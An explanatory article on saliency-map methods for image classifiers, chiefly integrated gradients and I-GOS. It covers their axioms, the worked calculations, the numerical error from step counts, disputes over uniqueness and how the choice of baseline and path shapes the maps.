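# Integrated gradients and I-GOS saliency maps: how they work, whether they are faithful, and whether people find them useful

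## What a saliency map is and what can be asked of it

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a picture of which parts of an input mattered to a model's output. Each pixel or region of an image gets an importance value, usually shown as a colour laid over the image. People make these maps because a deep neural network outputs an answer without an explanation. An engineer may want to know whether a classifier relies on the right part of a picture, or a doctor which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, count heatmaps among the most common forms of explanation, but warn that practitioners can read the same map differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it.

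*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that adds up a network's sensitivity to each pixel as the input changes from an uninformative image to the real one. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2020) built on this method with I-GOS, which searches for a small region whose removal changes the network's prediction.

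### One image, one classifier, one map

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) starts with a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled it "sheep" but also "cow". The saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. In another photograph, of two birds, the same network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" was on the left-hand bird.

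Read strictly, the "cow" map means only that the pixels of the black sheep raised the network's score for "cow" more than the other pixels did. Anyone can check this by painting over the sheep and seeing whether the score falls. The map does not show whether the animal's colour, outline or texture raised the score, or how the network came to make the mistake. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on their knowledge of such datasets, not on the map. The map also covers only one image and one class, so finding out whether ResNet50 generally mistakes black sheep for cows would require more photographs.

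### Score, gradient, baseline and mask

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The score can be the network's raw output or a probability, if a final step converts the outputs into numbers that add up to 1 across all classes. A saliency map explains the score of one chosen class, so the same photograph has different maps for "sheep" and "cow".

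The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each input value changes slightly. It contains one number for each colour value of each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all. The oldest and simplest kind of saliency map is the gradient drawn as a picture.

Importance also has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues argue this from the way people assign blame, since calling something a cause means imagining what would have happened without it. A photograph has no obvious equivalent of this absence, so the method needs a baseline, an input meant to carry no evidence for any class. They use a black image, while Qi and colleagues use a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The network's score for the class should be close to zero on either baseline.

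A mask is a grid of values from 0 to 1 that blends the image with the baseline. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with the baseline's pixel, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. If I is the image, B the baseline and M the mask, the blended image is

M × I + (1 − M) × B,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Covering the black sheep with blur means setting M to 0 over the sheep and 1 everywhere else.

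### Why a single gradient can mislead

The trouble with the plain gradient is that it describes tiny changes. Near the original image I₀ it gives a good approximation of the score f:

f(I) ≈ f(I₀) + ∇f(I₀) · (I − I₀),

where ∇f(I₀) is the gradient at I₀. But someone who looks at a heatmap usually wants to know what would change the decision, and that takes a large change, such as covering a whole animal. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, so the approximation can be badly wrong by then.

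Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example. Take a network with one input x and the output f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, the output differs by 1 between them, and only x can account for the difference. Yet the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and a gradient map would give x no importance. Specialists call this saturation. When a network is already highly confident in its answer, a small change in the feature that produced that answer may barely affect the output. Integrated gradients avoids this by also collecting gradients between the baseline and the input, including the stretch from 0 to 1 where the function rises.

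Gradients can also be erratic. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved in small steps from one image to a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel varied sharply. This may be why gradient maps tend to show scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues grant that these pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case a cleaner map would represent the decision less accurately.

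### Two families of methods

Ras and colleagues divide the methods for making saliency maps into two groups. Backpropagation-based methods pass the gradient, or some variant of it, from the output back through the layers to the input. Perturbation-based methods change the input, run the network again and see how the output changes.

The first group is fast. In timings by Qi and colleagues on one graphics card, integrated gradients took less than a second per image, while RISE, a perturbation method, took about a minute. Perturbation methods directly test larger changes to the image. However, an image with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop for that reason alone.

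Much of the research on integrated gradients and I-GOS compares them with six other methods. The first four pass a signal back through the network, and the last two perturb the input.

- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the gradient at the last layer that still preserves the layout of the image, and uses it to weight that layer's outputs into a coarse map, for example 14 by 14 cells.
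- Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, blocks negative values on the way back, which gives sharper pictures but no longer a true gradient.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps; it also works on top of other methods, including integrated gradients.
- Excitation Backprop, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, sends a signal down from the chosen class through positive connections only, dividing it among the units below according to their probability of "winning".
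- RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of them and fits a simple linear model to the network's answers.

Integrated gradients belongs with the first four. I-GOS draws on each family. It builds on *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which searches for the mask that lowers the class score most while covering little of the image. I-GOS uses integrated gradients to guide that search.

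Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores for comparing these maps without asking people. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the class's probability. A lower area is better, since removing the right pixels should make the probability collapse early. For the insertion score, the program adds pixels to a baseline in the same order, and a higher area is better. Each area is the average probability over the run, so it lies between 0 and 1.

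### Faithful, plausible, welcome, useful

Whether a map is good depends on what one wants from it. Deletion and insertion are attempts to measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They write about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to images. They also criticize many researchers for confusing the two or not saying which one they are testing.

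No saliency map can be perfectly faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which nobody could understand. Ribeiro and colleagues propose a weaker standard, that an explanation should at least match how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, which may be part of its appeal. In a test called the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Other measures count how many of the important pixels lie within such an outline, or ask people for their opinion. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and preferred maps whose highlights stayed on the object and off the background. All of these methods reward a map for agreeing with people. Petsiuk and colleagues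 show the problem with the example of a car on a road. If the network recognises the car partly from the road, a correct map will highlight the road, and a test based on the car's outline will give it a lower score. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, defines plausibility so that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

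Perceived usefulness is what people say about a map, for example that it helps or satisfies them, or that seeing it makes them trust the model more. Task usefulness is a measured improvement in something they do, such as predicting the model's next answer, spotting its faults or making a correct diagnosis. The two do not always go together. Li (2021) reports in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, a retrospective on the research that produced I-GOS, that in many of the group's user studies simple heatmaps raised people's trust without improving their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

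The choice of task also matters. Li's group tested explanations on people learning to distinguish four kinds of breast cancer cell. After a little practice, the participants did almost as well as the network, which left little room for the explanations to help. If the group had counted only correct answers, without a comparison to people who saw no explanation, the explanations would have looked successful. Li prefers to test whether people can predict what the network will do, including its mistakes.

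A well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows a map that fails on plausibility but does well on the other criteria. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. For a husky misclassified as a wolf, the LIME map highlighted the snow. The pointing game would count that as a miss, since the map's brightest area is nowhere near the dog. But the map correctly shows what the classifier was using, which we know because the experimenters planted the fault.

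The map also helped people notice what the classifier might be using. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any maps, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so seeing the photographs again may explain some of the change, but probably not most of the increase from 12 to 25 in those who mentioned snow.

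The opposite case, a map that looks right but misrepresents the model, is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that it may be the worst outcome, because people can act on an explanation and its accuracy can have legal consequences. Guided backpropagation is the method usually suspected of this. Its crisp outlines are attractive, but Qi and colleagues cite a 2018 mathematical analysis according to which the method partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in the picture each map was for. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 53% with deconvolution, an older method, even though Selvaraju and colleagues considered deconvolution's maps less attractive. That was their own judgment, which they did not test.

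*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested whether plausible maps are a sign of a sound model. It used training methods that rely on explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, which are cues, like the snow, that happen to accompany a class in the training data. It compared six ways of explaining the resulting models, including integrated gradients. Models that behaved better did not reliably have more plausible maps, and models with more plausible maps did not reliably depend less on the shortcut. Plausibility and faithfulness overlapped somewhat, in that both improved most clearly under the same two training objectives for one of the networks, but the connection is too weak to use one as a measure of the other.

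## Integrated gradients: definition, axioms and calculation

A map that looks right to people can still misrepresent the model, so human judgement cannot settle which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues instead wrote down axioms, mathematical properties that any reasonable way of dividing up credit should have, and designed integrated gradients to satisfy them.

### The formula

Let x be the input, a long list of numbers with one entry xᵢ for each colour value of each pixel. Let x′ be the baseline, for example a list of zeros for a black image, and let f be the score of the class in question. The method gives each entry an attribution, its share of the credit for the score:

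IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α marks a position on the straight path from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, x′ + α(x − x′) is the photograph at a fraction α of its full brightness, so α = 0.3 gives a copy at 30% brightness. The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for entry i at that copy. Since α runs over an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of this gradient over all the copies, from black to full brightness. The attribution is this average multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the amount by which the entry changes from baseline to input.

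An entry with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the network relies on it. This is a problem for dark objects when the baseline is black. An attribution is negative when the entry lowers the score on balance. The map shows the sum of the attributions of each pixel's colour values. Sundararajan and colleagues made such a map for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, colouring positive pixels green and negative ones red. They found that the rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

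An older method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel value by the gradient at the input photograph. Integrated gradients reduces to this method with a baseline of zero and a single step, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods.

### Why the attributions add up

Write g(α) for the score at position α on the path, so that g(0) is the score of the baseline and g(1) the score of the input. As α increases, each entry changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the score changes:

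g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up a rate of change over an interval gives the total change. Integrating the sum term by term, with each term becoming one attribution, yields

f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the network's score for the input and its score for the baseline. If the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "sheep" and the black baseline image 0.01, the attributions for "sheep" add up to 0.89. Because they are in the same units as the score, they can be meaningfully summed over a region or a type of feature. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and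 all other pairs −3%. They consider completeness most valuable where the number itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

The original proof of completeness assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up the slope gives 0 instead of 1. A more realistic example is max(x₁, x₂), which has no gradient where x₁ = x₂, and therefore none anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions that have a limit on how steep they can get and are differentiable at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the steepness condition. The path condition should rarely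 fail for a real photograph, since the path would have to run along a kink in the function and not just cross it.

### A worked example

This example calculates integrated gradients in full for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function for which the plain gradient gave x zero attribution. The baseline is again 0, and the input is 2.

On the path, x = 2α. The function is still rising while x is below 1, that is, while α is below ½. So the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, and its average is ½. The distance from baseline to input is 2, which gives

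IG = 2 × ½ = 1 = f(2) − f(0).

A computer cannot solve the integral exactly for a deep network, so it samples gradients along the path. Suppose it divides the path into four equal steps and computes the gradient at the midpoint of each, where x is 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 again gives 1. The answer is exact because the kink at x = 1 lies on the border between two steps.

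Other choices are less lucky. The sum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend uses the end of each of m steps instead of the middle:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m.

With five steps, the samples are at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the result is 0.8, which is 20% too low. With 25 steps, the result is 0.96.

### How many steps are enough

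Completeness provides a check on the calculation, even though nobody knows the true attributions for a real network. The program subtracts the network's score for the baseline from its score for the input and compares the difference with the sum of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the two within 5% of each other, and advise developers to add steps if they do not. For a translation network, which was more strongly nonlinear, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Each step requires one gradient computation, and the program can process many steps at once.

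Later measurements suggest the lower end of that range is optimistic for image classifiers. In *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, Swain and Singhi (2024) ran the check on about 40,000 photographs that the classifier InceptionV3 had labelled correctly.

| Steps | Average error, evenly spaced steps | Average error, optimised spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71% | 40% |
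| 32 | 37% | 22% |
| 64 | 17% | 12% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Even 128 steps did not quite reach the 5% target on average. The gradients changed fastest at around a tenth of full brightness, where Swain and Singhi think the picture becomes visible to the network. They therefore used a sample of 200 images to find the most useful places along the path for the steps. This helped a lot with few steps but hardly at all with 128.

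The number of steps needed varies greatly between models. In one experiment in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides credit among routes through the network rather than among pixels, the error was below 1% with eight steps, the fewest tested. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral needed about 500 steps before the error settled, and the researchers used 1,000 for Qwen. A number that works for one model may not be enough for another, so anyone using the method should check the error each time.

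A map can pass the check and still be wrong, because errors in individual attributions can cancel. A theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shows that the gap equals the numerical error in the sum of all the attributions. If one pixel's value is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the two errors don't change the total. For this reason, Swain and Singhi describe the gap as a lower bound on the true error. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) met the same problem in *Robust Attribution Regularization* when they trained networks to have stable attributions. A penalty on the sum alone let individual attributions change a great deal, as long as the changes offset each other.

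A stricter check is to repeat the calculation with many more steps and compare the results entry by entry. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* used 512 steps as its reference. At 64 steps, the lists of the largest contributions overlapped with the reference lists by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images. This is good evidence that the formula was calculated accurately, but not that the formula, with that baseline, answers the question someone wanted to ask.

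### What the axioms rule out

Completeness is one of six axioms. Gradient maps generally fail it, because they contain slopes and not shares of a total.

Sensitivity (a) requires that if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails, as the worked example shows. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution also fail, since they pass a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active at the input. Integrated gradients passes because every unchanged feature gets zero, so by completeness the whole difference goes to the one that changed. Completeness alone is not sufficient, although Sundararajan and colleagues write as if it were. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a method could satisfy completeness and still give the credit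 to a feature that never changed.

Sensitivity (b), also called the dummy axiom, is the converse requirement that a feature the model ignores must get zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that one form of SHAP, a popular attribution method, violates this axiom. This form represents a missing feature by averaging the model's output over training examples that match on the features still present. A feature the model never uses can then get credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. In their test on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, the method gave those seven inputs non-zero attributions. Someone checking a lending model in this way could wrongly conclude that it uses an applicant's sex.

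Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions. Consider

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

f and g are two arrangements of the same function. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and integrated gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass credit backwards layer by layer, give different attributions for f and g because they use differences over large steps instead of true gradients, and the chain rule does not hold for such differences. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. An engineer who wants to know how a network arrives at its output might want the attributions to differ between arrangements, which a method that satisfies this axiom cannot provide.

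Linearity requires that if an ensemble averages the scores of two networks, its map is the average of their maps. The form of SHAP that Sundararajan and Najmi criticise also violates linearity, even for an ensemble of two very small decision trees.

The symmetry axiom applies when swapping two features never changes the score. If these features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions. Whether this holds can depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Attributions along any smooth path add up to the same total, which depends only on the endpoints, but different paths divide it differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If the path is drawn in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area below the path and the attribution of x₂ is the area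 above it. The diagonal gives ½ to each. A path along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, although the two features play identical roles.

### The same formula in economics

Economists had this formula decades earlier. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a rule for sharing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Replacing the cost with the network's score and the demands with pixel values turns the Aumann–Shapley rule into integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

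Economists also have a rival rule, Shapley–Shubik. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages the score change from each feature's switch over every possible order. The two rules can disagree sharply, for example on f = min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3).

On the straight path, the point at position α is (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller number. Raising x₁ a little raises the minimum by the same amount, and raising x₂ doesn't change it. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ the full credit of 1 and x₂ none.

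Shapley–Shubik averages the credit each variable gets over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can switch from 0 to 1. If x₁ switches first, the minimum of 1 and 0 is still 0, and the output reaches 1 only when x₂ switches, so x₂ gets the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets it. Each variable therefore gets ½ on average.

Both answers are defensible. Integrated gradients credits only the bottleneck, while Shapley–Shubik credits both numbers because the output needs both. The symmetry axiom does not favor either answer, because the values 1 and 3 differ. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective, and their objections to Shapley–Shubik are mainly practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which gives far too many orders to compute, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The intermediate images also mix pixels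 from the photograph and the baseline, so they may be unlike anything in the training data.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Shapley's rule is related to integrated gradients. Suppose each feature moves from its baseline value to its input value in many small steps instead of one jump, and the steps of all the features come in random order. As the steps get smaller, the features change more nearly in proportion, and the average route approaches a straight line. If the function is smooth, applying Shapley's idea to these steps therefore leads to integrated gradients.

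### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that integrated gradients is very nearly the only method that satisfies their axioms. According to them, any method that satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness must be a path method, which adds up gradients along a route from baseline to input. They considered only monotone routes, in which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. They also claimed that, among path methods, only the straight line preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley–Shubik, also satisfy the axioms. Other researchers have since found counterexamples to both the path-method claim and the symmetry claim.

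The claim about path methods relies on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 for cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, the cost never falls when a participant demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's score may well fall when a pixel gets brighter, so its attributions must sometimes be negative. Once negative attributions are possible, the four axioms do not exclude a path that doubles back.

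For the function x₁ × x₂, suppose the route starts at (0, 0), goes once anticlockwise around the edge of the unit square, and then follows the bottom and right-hand edges to (1, 1). The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But x₁ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the product, and no average of monotone routes could give that result. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average of routes, monotone or not.

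The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only to two features that equal each other in the baseline and also in the input. Lerma and Lucas constructed a route that is straight in that case and curved in all others, so it never violates the axiom. They admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason for it to rule out using the straight line. Sundararajan and Najmi had offered a second uniqueness proof from different axioms, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that it had the same weakness as the appeal to Friedman's theorem. Despite these criticisms, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites the original claim as established.

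The repair begins by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the score. The axiom excludes the route around the square. Together with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b), it does imply that a method is an average over monotone paths. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

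- Among methods that use a single monotone path, symmetry and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. It forces the path to have the same shape for every input, which excludes the curved routes of Lerma and Lucas.
- Among all methods that use a baseline, it is the only one with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality applies when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Each feature's credit must then be proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Shapley–Shubik gives 170 and 46.
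- The third set consists of linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b) and symmetric monotonicity. The last of these compares slopes: if the score is at least as steep in one feature as in another throughout, the first must get at least as much credit per unit of change. Networks with ReLUs need either non-decreasing positivity in addition or a slightly reworded version of this axiom.
- The fourth set starts from products of powers. With a baseline of zero, x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ must give x₁ 100 shares of the credit and x₂ one share, because x₁ occurs 100 times in the multiplication. A continuity condition extends this rule to other smooth functions.

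These results correct the mathematics, but the axioms they add are less compelling than the original ones. One original axiom gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores, which is hard to object to. Proportionality, an added axiom, makes good sense for investors in the same fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since no cost-sharing rule can have every desirable property.

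Three of these four characterisations start from a broader class of methods and arrive at the straight line, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they say that each one fixes the path in advance. But they are right that someone who rejects one of the axioms has no reason to accept the conclusion. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) takes a more modest approach. The user or a generative model first chooses the path, and a set of axioms then determines only how to divide the credit along it.

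Little of this dispute matters to someone computing a map. Integrated gradients still has all six of the original properties, but the argument that anyone who accepts those properties must use the method no longer holds.

### Why axioms, and what they leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would isolate the quality of the method. If removing the pixels that a map ranks as most important barely changes the score, the map may be wrong, the network may be behaving strangely, or the damaged image may be so unnatural that its score means little. Comparing the map with a human outline of the object does not help either, because the network may also use the background. In one of their photographs, of a butterfly on a leaf, the map also highlighted the leaf, perhaps correctly.

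An axiom avoids these problems because we can prove that a method satisfies it. Completeness holds for every suitable network and every image, so no test set is needed. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method, which seems too strong. The axioms rule out specific faults, such as credit for an unused feature, but a method can be free of all these faults and still give a misleading answer to a practical question.

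Integrated gradients attributions depend on the baseline the input is compared with, and the user may not intend that comparison. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With baseline (1, 0), x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both results satisfy completeness, and the axioms don't identify the right baseline for a photograph.

A more serious problem is that people tend to misread an attribution as the effect of removing a feature. Attributions divide up the total change in output along one path, on which all the features grow together, so they do not predict what happens when one feature is removed and the others stay. In the min(x₁, x₂) example at (1, 3), x₂ has an attribution of zero, yet setting x₂ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, just as setting x₁ to zero would. With x₁ × x₂ and baseline (0, 0), each feature has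 an attribution of ½, but removing either one lowers the output by 1. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions support conclusions about cause and effect only under further assumptions about where the data came from, which researchers rarely state and the data even more rarely satisfy.

This matters to doctors and engineers who want to know whether a classifier relies on a particular part of a scan or photograph. If "relies on" means that the answer would change without that part, a large attribution is a reason to test it, but a small one does not show that the network could do without it. Theorems also show that no complete and linear method can reliably answer certain questions. The attributions do not reveal how features work together either. Both x₁ × x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give attributions of ½ and ½, although each feature is useless without the other in the product and contributes on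 its own in the average. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such interactions or the logic that the network follows.

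## How the choice of baseline and path changes the map

The axioms of integrated gradients let the user choose the baseline and the path from it to the photograph. Either choice can change the map a great deal, even when the network stays the same.

### What a baseline hides

The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, and a black object disappears from the map when the baseline is black. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this with a correctly classified photograph of a killer whale, for which the map left out the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour hides that colour instead.

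Integrated gradients gives no attribution to a feature whose value equals the baseline. This is reasonable when the baseline value means that the feature is missing, but black is a real colour, so a black baseline can hide black pixels that matter to the model. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A reading of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of 0 it receives no attribution for the model's warning.

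A blurred copy of the photograph avoids fixed colours but biases the map towards edges and textures. Each blurred pixel is an average of its surroundings, so pixels in smooth areas hardly differ from the baseline and show up only faintly. Random noise avoids this bias, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance, and those pixels will be missing from the map. Averaging the maps from many random baselines fills the gaps. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) also argue, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, that noise can add features to the intermediate images that the photograph never contained, and that the map may then highlight them.

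Expected gradients uses photographs from the training data as baselines and averages the results. This hides no particular colour, but the calculation needs more samples to converge. Sturmfels and colleagues tested these options on 1,000 images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score fell. Random and training-data baselines did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble how it removes pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

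*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) compared baselines by checking the maps against objects or lesions that people had marked. Its measure is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The images came from two collections of everyday photographs, ImageNet and Open Images, and a set of retina images.

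| Baseline for integrated gradients | ImageNet | Open Images | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

The baselines rank in the reverse order for photographs and retinas, so a baseline that works well on one kind of image may work poorly on another. These figures measure plausibility more than faithfulness. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, scored 0.610 on ImageNet and 0.606 on Open Images, where it beat integrated gradients with all three baselines.

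It may be better to treat the baseline as part of the question a map is used to answer. Xu and colleagues made three maps of one photograph of a baboon. With a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline, only colour changes along the path, and the map highlighted the animal's pink face and bottom. The map made with a black baseline highlighted the light parts, and the one made with progressive blurring highlighted the shape of the head and limbs. All three could be correct, because each explains a different change in the score.

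### Why the order of changes matters

Different paths between the same endpoints can give different attributions. For the function x₁ × x₂, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes ½ to each feature, while a path that changes x₁ first and then x₂ attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is still 0 while x₁ changes, so x₁ gets no attribution. When x₂ changes, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets all of it. Changing x₂ first would give all the attribution to x₁.

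The same thing can happen in a photograph. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when both the wheels and the frame are visible. A path that reveals the wheels first would give most of the credit to the frame, because the frame appears last. The straight path avoids this by brightening everything at the same rate, but it has another problem.

### Where the speckle comes from

Integrated gradients maps of photographs often contain scattered bright pixels far from the object. Much of this speckle seems to come from stretches of the path where the score has stopped changing.

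A stretch of the path where the score is flat can still add to the map, because the pixels' contributions can be large and cancel each other out. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 5 and −5, and a step brightens both by 0.01. Their contributions are 0.05 and −0.05, so the score stays the same, but both pixels now have a visible attribution. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that each pixel's own contributions often do not cancel over many steps, because gradients at different points along the path tend to resemble each other rather than vary randomly in sign. In one of their examples, the score hardly moved after the first 30% of the path, yet the gradients stayed large to the end.

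Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters by splitting the path where the score had made 90% of its total rise and calculating a map for each part. By completeness, the attributions from the second part add up to only 10% of the total. But the sum of their absolute values was larger than the first part's, by a factor of 2.5 for the classifier Inception-v3 and 1.8 for two others, on average over 2,500 images. The gradients were smaller in the second part, but that part was long, since Inception-v3 reached the 90% mark after only 28% of the path.

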